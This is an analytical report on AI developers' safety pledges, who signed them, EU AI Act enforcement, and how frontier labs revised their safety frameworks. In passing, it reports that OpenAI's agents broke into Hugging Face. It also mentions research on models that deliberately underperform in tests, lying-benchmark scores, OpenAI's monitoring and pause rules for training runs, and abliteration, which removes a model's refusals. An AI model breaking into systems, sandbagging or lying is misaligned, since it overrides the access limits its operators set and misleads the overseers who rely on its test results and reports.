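Customers and investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic much for dropping its pledge to pause. Nine months later, it raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Investors probably wouldn't have paid that much if they had expected customers to leave over the change. Some may even have preferred a company that was free to keep working without a pause.

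**Public criticism.** The day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a group of prominent critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

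"Quietly" doesn't accurately describe the February rewrite, which made headlines, though it may better describe some of the smaller edits. The signatories also had different complaints. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that they included Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants AI development to go faster. He presumably signed for reasons other than the loss of the pledge to pause, so some of this criticism would have come even if Anthropic had never changed its policy.

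Investors had only a day to respond to the statement, so it is not a good test of whether criticism affects them. The statement may matter more over time, by making it harder for Anthropic to recruit or to persuade governments that it can regulate itself.

Criticism for retreating from a commitment does much more damage to the reputation of a company that promised a lot than to one that promised little. The critics singled out Anthropic because, in their view, it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", although they say its rivals are in the same race. A developer that never promised to pause can't harm its reputation by dropping that promise.

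Penalties for leaving have a limited effect because they apply only to developers that have joined. A penalty of 4 would keep all five developers in the group once they had joined. But a developer that hadn't joined could still get 6 by staying out, compared with 2.5 by becoming the fifth member. A larger penalty would also give a cautious developer more reason not to sign, in case it later wanted to leave.

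## Developers that do not sign

A non-signer is a developer that has not accepted a given pledge or code, either because it refused or because nobody asked it to sign. It therefore cannot be accused of breaking that commitment. A developer can be a non-signer of one text and a signer of another. Microsoft stayed out of the White House accord in September 2026 but signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security six weeks later. Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call.

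The table also includes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company can follow the code's practices to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

| Developer | White House accord | Paris Call | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | No | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | No | Refused |
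| xAI | Signed | No | Safety chapter only |
| Nvidia | Signed | No | No |
| Microsoft | No | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | No | No | Signed |
| Mistral AI | No | Signed | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three, but every American or European developer in the table signed at least one.

Even the list of signatories can be uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI. Canada had noted that the statement was still open to new endorsements, which explains the additional governments but not Sakana AI's absence. The Dutch version also adds verification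 to the subjects on which the signatories want immediate results.

### Attending without signing

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch at which other executives agreed the accord, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support among the guests. Zuckerberg said he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to".

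It is unclear why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. They had at most about a week to consider the text, and they may have disliked its wording or the idea of signing a competitor's draft.

Both companies have made other commitments by signing the Seoul pledge, publishing safety frameworks and accepting the whole EU code. Microsoft also signed a testing agreement in May with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the Commerce Department later removed its announcement of the agreement. The deletion doesn't show that the agreement ended, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check what Microsoft has promised.

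Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so they avoided promising to appoint an external auditor. They may still benefit if the accord increases public trust in AI. Their advantage over the six signatories is probably small, because the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Their main loss may be influence, since the signatories are to meet regularly to set safety standards that Microsoft and Amazon could later face pressure to follow.

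Google's absence from the Paris Call is also hard to explain. The commitments were not too demanding for Google, which had already accepted more detailed duties under the EU code. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US did not sign, although its Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. US reluctance does not fully explain Google's absence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed without their government. President Macron's announcement that he had obtained commitments from everyone was only loosely true, because at least one participant had not signed.

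### Refusing the EU code

Companies that refuse to sign the EU code must still meet their duties under the AI Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025).

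Neither decision changed what the law requires. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) adds that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

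A company that signs can point to the code as its method of compliance, and the Commission will mainly check whether it follows the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what a refuser must do instead:

- It must comply by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.
- The Commission expects it to explain how those measures meet its legal duties, for instance by comparing them with the code's.
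- It may receive more requests for information, and more requests for access to test its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works.

If Meta tests its models for dangerous abilities differently from how the code describes, it could list the differences and argue that its tests work just as well. Meta would have more freedom than Google to choose its methods, but also more to prove. xAI can rely on the code for safety but has to make its own case on transparency and copyright.

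When the Commission approved the code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some basis, since a company that knows it may face more inspections if it refuses isn't choosing entirely freely. But most of the pressure comes from the AI Act, which would require companies to manage the same risks even without the code.

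The law also limits what a signatory gains by leaving. A company that leaves the EU code still has to satisfy the regulator, as Meta does, whereas a developer that leaves an ordinary pledge no longer has to do what it promised. Signatories can withdraw from the code at any time, and when the Commission updates it, each company will be invited to sign the new version. Some may already have left. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 companies at the start, but by September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI. Mergers or closures could explain part of the fall.

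### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give models already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra year after enforcement starts therefore covers Meta's older models but not any newer ones it offers in Europe.

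Publishing a model's weights would not free Meta from the AI Act's safety duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not the most advanced ones. Constantin (2026) makes this point about Muse Spark 1.3 in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the time, Meta had not decided whether to release that model's weights.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could be far more than 3% of its turnover.

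The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office expected companies to have prepared their documents and either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. It asked providers of the most advanced models further questions.

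So far, the office has treated the code as optional, as the law intends. It is not yet clear whether companies that refused to sign are getting more questions than signatories, as the Commission said they might. The office may struggle to ask many, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. If they can examine only a few companies closely, Meta could face less extra scrutiny for refusing than the Commission's warning suggests.

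The AI Office may also lack information about signatories. OpenAI signed the whole code, yet the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained publicly about this, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office has since opened complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on the models, and whistleblowers. These could expose problems at any provider, whether or not it signed.

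### Laboratories outside the room

A developer can also be a non-signer because it was not invited to sign. US officials briefed only a handful of companies on their voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose national-security risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that, according to a person familiar with the briefing, officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions.

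Smaller and open-source laboratories worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Some developers that publish their weights don't know whether they could submit a model, and they can't see the list of "trusted partners" that get early access to the most powerful models. But Nolan also reports that being left out could help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. A reviewed developer may have to wait up to 30 days and limit its own employees' access to the model during that time.

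Which effect is stronger probably depends on the customer. A bank or government agency may insist on a reviewed model, while a start-up may want the newest one it can afford. A small laboratory can't decide whether to seek a review without knowing the conditions. The government could largely answer this complaint by publishing who may apply and how, which would not reveal how it tests for hacking ability.

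Leaving downloadable models out of the framework makes some sense, even though critics point out that this omits the models that worry Washington most, from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those developers would be unlikely to give the US government a model before release, and once they publish the weights, American testers can download them without permission. The government can still find out what the model can do, but it loses the chance to act before release.

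### Chinese developers

The Chinese developers in the table signed none of the three texts, and China's government did not sign the Paris Call. Some Chinese companies have nonetheless made safety promises. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline for publishing a framework. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. These promises resemble those that American companies made to the White House in 2023.

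Since August 2023, Chinese law has also required developers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessments deal largely with political and illegal content, so a model that passes could still help someone make a biological weapon.

The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that supply the EU market, including Chinese developers. The European Commission could fine Alibaba, which does business in Europe, more easily than a laboratory that only posts model weights online. It could also order a company to stop offering a model, but it couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

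A Chinese developer may gain customers when American companies delay a release or refuse more requests. It may also lose the trust of foreign governments and businesses, and signing a Western pledge might not restore that trust if they don't believe anyone could check the developer's conduct. Chinese and American developers therefore have a reason to make their tests comparable, even if they never sign the same pledge.

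### Is a non-signer less safe?

For most pledges, careful developers are probably only slightly more likely to sign than careless ones, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a developer is careless. People often treat it as a warning sign, which would be reasonable if the difference were large.

Suppose half of all developers are careful. If a pledge requires little, perhaps 80% of the careful developers sign it, along with 70% of the careless ones. Of those that don't sign, 40% are careful, not much below the original 50%. Now suppose a different pledge requires safeguards that careless developers don't want to pay for, so only 20% of them sign, while 80% of careful developers still do. Then only 20% of the non-signers are careful. A developer's decision not to sign is therefore worrying only when signing would have required it to do something difficult.

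Neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call required much that leading developers weren't already doing, so we learn little from Microsoft not signing the accord or Google not signing the Paris Call. Signing can also make a developer look more committed to safety than it is. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call, but missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework and came last in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index.

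Microsoft did not sign the accord, but it supports stricter rules than any in the accord. Two months after the accord, it called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also wants graduated limits on AI that does research into AI with little human direction, and it wants legislatures to authorize governments in advance to restrict dangerous projects' access to computing power. It argues that companies and countries are in a race "being run without rules".

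Microsoft's proposals are good evidence that it did not refuse the accord out of hostility to regulation, but a company can ask for strict laws and still run its own models carelessly. Mandatory testing would also bind Microsoft's competitors, so supporting it puts the company at less of a disadvantage than accepting the same duty alone. The requirement would apply only to "frontier-defining models", which would exempt any company whose models trail the leaders'. Microsoft's test results and safeguards would be better evidence of whether its models are safe.

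Meta's refusal to sign the EU code deserves more attention, because the code is detailed and signing has legal consequences. Meta may want to use different methods that work as well, or it may want to do less. Its report to the AI Office should help show which, but the public may never see it.

### Does one non-signer defeat a pledge?

A signatory that wants to relax its commitments can argue that restraint is useless when another developer never signed. Whether this argument is right depends on the danger. For accidents, a non-signer adds to the total risk but doesn't cancel the reduction the signatories have achieved. In the earlier accident example, the total risk fell from 9.6% to 2% when four of the five developers stopped and the fifth carried on.

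A terrorist may need only one unguarded model, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on how capable a non-signer's models are. A capable rival can immediately undo the signatories' protection and can also release Anthropic from both of its conditional duties to delay a model. A developer far behind the frontier has neither effect, and attackers can't use its models for anything that requires the newest capabilities.

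But followers catch up, so restraint by the leaders often delays the danger without permanently preventing it. Suppose the signatories withhold a model that can break into a common type of hospital software, and a non-signer releases one with the same ability eight months later. If hospitals can install fixes within six months, the pledge has given them enough time. If they need two years, it has delayed the attacks but prevented only some of them. Microsoft recommends using the interval between a breakthrough and its wider spread to repair the systems that attackers could target, starting with software flaws and critical infrastructure. The shorter the interval, the more those repairs depend on work that defenders began before the breakthrough.

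It also matters whether the non-signer keeps its model closed. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users and add filters later, even if it never promised to. A government can also intervene, as the US did in June with export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

None of these measures works on copies that people have already downloaded. Users can edit a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration. Signatories of the Paris Call acknowledge this risk but want to preserve the benefits of open weights for research and safety. They promise to build shutdown mechanisms only for operations "within their control", which excludes copies running on other people's machines. A developer of downloadable models could therefore sign the Paris Call, keep every promise in it, and still weaken other developers' protection against misuse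 more than a closed developer that refused to sign.

A capable developer that has not signed comes closest to defeating a pledge against misuse when it releases a downloadable model. The signatories can't recall the model, and their restraint can no longer delay misuse of its abilities. Their restraint still matters for any dangerous ability that only their models have, so the free availability of a weaker model doesn't justify the leading developers dropping all their safeguards.

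Governments can also influence some non-signers through their suppliers. Microsoft proposes that companies selling frontier-scale computing power be required to find out who is buying it and who ultimately controls its use. This rule would cover purchases by signers and non-signers alike, but it would not cover developers that train on their own chips in a country without such a rule.

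## Revision and weakening: how the frameworks have changed

A developer that keeps revising its safety framework in its own favour can end up with almost as much freedom as one that never published a framework. A revision weakens a framework if it permits an action that the earlier text forbade or removes a check on the developer. Anyone who says that a company has weakened its framework should therefore be able to name the newly permitted action or the removed check.

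Suppose a company promises to test all its models every three months for the ability to help a novice make a pathogen. It also promises that its board will release a model with that ability only if filters stop 95% of dangerous requests. The company could weaken this promise by changing any of five things:

- the threshold, if it counts only models that can guide a novice through every step;
- the required safeguard, if it accepts filters that stop 80% of requests;
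- the timing, if it tests every six months;
- the scope, if it tests only the models it sells;
- who decides, if the chief executive can approve a release without the board.

Vaguer wording can also weaken a commitment. A company that replaces "every three months" with "regularly" can wait five months and argue that it kept its word.

A weaker promise doesn't always make a company's conduct more dangerous, because the old rule may have achieved little or prevented something better. A company can also weaken one clause and strengthen another in the same revision, and there is no agreed way to judge their combined effect.

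### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic made the first large revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, when it replaced version 1.0 with version 2.0. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version since the first.

In 2024, Anthropic extended the time it allowed itself between tests of its models from three months to six, to avoid rushed tests. It could then wait five months between tests, which would have broken its earlier promise.

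Whether the longer interval was more dangerous depends on how much the tests improved. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability at a random moment. If Anthropic tests every three months and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the ability, finding it takes 4.5 months on average. That includes 1.5 months until the next test and an average of three more months for missed detections. If Anthropic tests every six months with a 90% chance of detection, the average falls to about 3.7 months, but if the chance stays at 50%, it rises to nine months. Six-monthly tests find the ability sooner on average only if each has more than an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic also had to test after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, so the interval mattered most for improvements made after the main training run.

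Anthropic changed a threshold too. Version 1.0 of its framework automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. From version 2.0, such a model led only to more tests and faster preparation, so Anthropic could run it under existing safeguards. The company said it no longer believed that this level of ability required stronger safeguards. It also stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often.

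Other changes in version 2.0 strengthened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can greatly speed up AI research. It also began writing reports on each model's abilities and safeguards, and asking staff and outside experts to critique them.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before it built models at the current one. On its website, Anthropic described that month's changes as minor and did not mention the dropped promise, although it recorded the change in the policy's changelog. The same revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme.

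In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision also excluded skilled engineers acting alone and less skilled employees recruited by a foreign government.

Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights. But one insider who stole and published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model at once. The change weakens the framework, although it is small in wording and may be reasonable.

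### The removal of the pause commitment

Anthropic weakened its framework most in February 2026, with version 3.0. Version 2.2 already had an escape clause for cases in which a rival had passed a threshold without similar protection, so a fair comparison of the two versions needs a case in which Anthropic is ahead.

Suppose Anthropic builds the first model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop biological weapons, and it can't stop other states from stealing the weights. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have had to pause until it had protections stronger than ASL-3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead requires it to apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use and to give policymakers recommendations about the threat. The new policy only recommends stronger security to the industry. Anthropic's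 duty to delay when it is in the lead covers only models that can automate AI research, so it could continue without the stronger protections.

Version 3.0 also removed a check on automated research. Under the previous version, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that this was becoming harder to say with confidence. Two weeks later, the company removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic may still include some of the same analysis in its Risk Reports.

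The policy's scope also narrowed. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks, and its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Cyber operations had never been a full category in the policy, only an ability Anthropic was assessing. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model showed in the first half of 2026 that it could find thousands of unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic released only a safeguarded successor to the public. It was most cautious about a danger its policy no longer listed, so the weaker text did not lead directly to weaker conduct.

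Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but, as Williams and Freund note, did not lower any protection already in place. It also took on new duties to publish regular Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally, and to try to match competitors' better safeguards.

### Smaller changes since April 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0. The clearest improvement came on 29 April, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to reject management's choice of reviewer.

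In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February version covered models that could significantly help an expert team create a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. The May version covers models that can replace one of the world's few leading specialists in creating weapons about as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold is stricter because it includes less destructive weapons, but looser because significant help to an expert team no longer counts unless the model can also replace such a specialist.

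The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might include AI that only made researchers twice as productive. In April Anthropic ruled that out, because doubling the amount of research work doesn't necessarily double progress. It said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy, but acknowledged in the changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

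The July version sets a demanding standard, which is met only if Anthropic's models could replace its whole research staff or if progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

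Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restore that old pace. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic argues that progress in this case would probably continue at the same pace. The earlier wording left unclear whether this case would cross the threshold, so the July edit is a weakening only if the more cautious reading of that wording was correct. The edit matters because compulsory outside review and Anthropic's two duties to delay a model depend on this threshold.

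In July Anthropic also cut the minimum audience for its full Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to 200 employees, and the policy has no rule about who they should be. Other employees may get a version with a few redactions, which could omit a fact that matters to the risk assessment. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. That is a sensible reason to limit access, but employees who have read the full report are among the people best placed to object when the public version leaves out too much.

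Another July edit lets Anthropic leave out of a Risk Report any models released in the 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, customers could use such a model for about seven months before a report covers it. Anthropic must still publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which narrows this gap. The same revision also strengthens the policy, because Anthropic promised to disclose each redaction in the public version, though its previous report had already done so.

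| Version | What changed | Effect of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Timing | Six months between tests instead of three | Weaker |
| 2.0 | Threshold | A self-copying model no longer triggers stronger safeguards | Weaker |
| 2.0 | Threshold | AI that greatly speeds up AI research now counts | Stronger |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Timing | Anthropic can build a model before defining tests for the next level | Weaker |
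| 2.2 (May 2025) | Scope | The security standard excludes more insiders | Weaker |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Required safeguards | Anthropic can continue in some cases where it had to pause | Weaker |
| 3.0 | New duty | Regular reports on overall risk | Stronger |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Who decides | The LTBT can request reviews and reject reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Threshold | New definition of novel weapons | Mixed |
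| 3.4 (July 2026) | Threshold | Steady progress doesn't count, however much AI contributes | Arguably weaker |
| 3.4 | Scope | Fewer staff see full reports | Weaker |
| 3.4 | New duty | Anthropic discloses each redaction | Stronger |

### OpenAI's draft and its successor

OpenAI published its first framework as a draft in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The 2023 version ruled out releasing any model whose risk after safeguards was above medium, so OpenAI could already have released a model with a dangerous ability if its protections were good enough. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI rates the ability itself and then judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune's report that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models makes the change sound larger than it was, because the new rating doesn't take safeguards into account. But OpenAI no longer grades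 the risk that remains after safeguards, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it now accepts more risk.

The removal of persuasion is a clearer weakening. In the draft, a model reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could now build such a model without the framework requiring any safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will deal with persuasion in other ways, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion partly calls for a society-wide response, but he doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards in some cases when a rival's are weak.

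The 2025 version is stronger in other ways. OpenAI added a required Safeguards Report and listed new research areas, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, though these areas don't yet trigger safeguards.

Some thresholds are too vague to compare well. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks whether a model reaches the High level in biology if it enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or only if it enables all of them. OpenAI could switch between these interpretations without revising the framework's text.

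OpenAI could also change who does the work without changing the framework's text. The 2023 draft gave a Preparedness team the job of testing models, forecasting risks and reporting to the Safety Advisory Group. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Comparing versions of the framework would not show whether it does.

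In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its practices but not its framework. It had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during tests or during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

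These are demanding rules, but OpenAI announced them in a blog post and could drop them without revising its framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the following month, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize such practices. Until it exists, outsiders can't say whether the rewrite is weaker or stronger than the 2025 version.

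### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has widened its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the risks from models it uses internally, according to the Future of Life Institute. But one of the institute's reviewers concluded that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. This is a judgement about the overall result of the changes, and confirming it would require identifying a case in which Google once promised to stop and may now continue. The institute also finds it unclear which body inside Google can halt a release without the agreement of its executives.

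The same reviewer found that Meta had retreated from its pause commitments. Meta also strengthened its framework, which covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons in December 2025 but had provisions on loss of control by mid-2026. Reviewers praised how Meta analyses possible threats but complained that it doesn't disclose its thresholds and gives its board no power over releases.

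xAI made its framework much stronger in August 2025, when it replaced its placeholder draft with a version that set the 50% limit on the MASK benchmark for lying. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under that limit at 49%, as Gallagher reports. A model that narrowly passes such a generous limit may still lie very often.

By mid-2026, the institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. If xAI removed that link after August 2025, it weakened its framework. The reviewers may instead have considered the limit meaningless because no specific person was responsible for enforcing it.

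### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and grades developers about twice a year. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms.

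Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas for an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2.

| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score | Safety framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
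| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral AI | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in its text. The C matches OpenAI's score of 2.28, which is just below the 2.3 required for a C+.

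In its index, the Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided promises to pause if their models approach a dangerous level. It finds that between 2024 and 2026 the four companies also dropped their earlier bans on military work. Dropping the bans matters for how people use AI, but it is mostly separate from the safety frameworks.

An overall grade shows little about whether a company has weakened its framework. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it got a C+ in both. It also received the highest grade for safety frameworks, because the reviewers considered its policy the most detailed. Grades measure a framework against the reviewers' standards, so a company can weaken a good framework and still get the highest grade for it.

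The institute also makes the criticism of Anthropic sound more widely shared than its detailed findings support. In its summary, it attributes to "reviewers" the view that the retreats have "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but it later attributes the phrase to a single reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. It then says Anthropic will now only consider a pause, depending on its competitors, omitting the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay.

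Some of the scoring reflects the institute's own campaigns. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. Another gives them credit for answering the institute's survey. Both indicators are in the information-sharing area, so they affect the overall score but not the grades for safety frameworks.

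The choice of experts may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have strong concerns about advanced AI. They may set a higher standard, which would lower every company's grade without necessarily changing the order. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and so let customers add their own safety controls. This may explain some of Mistral's low score, but customers' controls do not replace the framework that Mistral promised in Seoul and had not published.

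The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and can't always distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. This matters less when judging revisions, because the old and new texts are usually public. The index is most useful for identifying which clauses to compare.

### Was competition the cause?

Anthropic says it dropped the pledge to pause because of competition. It argues in version 3.0 that it can't commit alone to standards that other developers may ignore. This explanation conveniently puts some of the blame on its rivals, but outsiders had expected something similar. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted that companies would "easily" discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns.

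Anthropic discarded its pledge to pause, as they had predicted, but that doesn't prove their reasoning. The company attributes the decision to rivals, not investors. Discarding the pledge also wasn't easy, since the rewrite took a year and drew a good deal of criticism.

The case for competition as the cause is strong for two of the changes, the dropped promise to pause and OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards, but weak for most of the others. A developer without rivals would have had much less reason to drop a promise to pause, because a pause would have lost it some income but no competitor could have overtaken it. OpenAI's clause would serve no purpose without rivals. However, a developer without rivals might still have lengthened the interval between tests to improve them, or decided that protecting against every kind of insider took too many resources for the safety it added.

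Immature tests explain much of the October 2024 revision, including the end of the sixfold safety buffer. But uncertainty can also make a company more careful. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated research, it promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Weak tests gave Anthropic a reason to change how it measured danger, but they did not require it to give up the pause.

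**Unworkable rules.** If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic couldn't soon have protected its model weights from states without pausing or severely slowing development, the old promise was unworkable only for a company that wanted to stay at the frontier. The explanation that rules were unworkable therefore depends partly on competition. Some rules, such as asking a board to approve tests that kept changing, were unworkable for reasons unrelated to competition.

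**Government pressure.** Governments seem to have pushed companies towards fuller frameworks more than weaker ones. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU. A company might also weaken a promise for fear that a court would enforce it, but this poorly explains why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, because it had already written a separate document to satisfy California's law. The US government demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's model, but Anthropic refused and gave up the contract. The lack of regulation may have mattered more. Williams and Freund quote Karnofsky as saying that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", so Anthropic could not count on a law to hold its rivals to the same standard.

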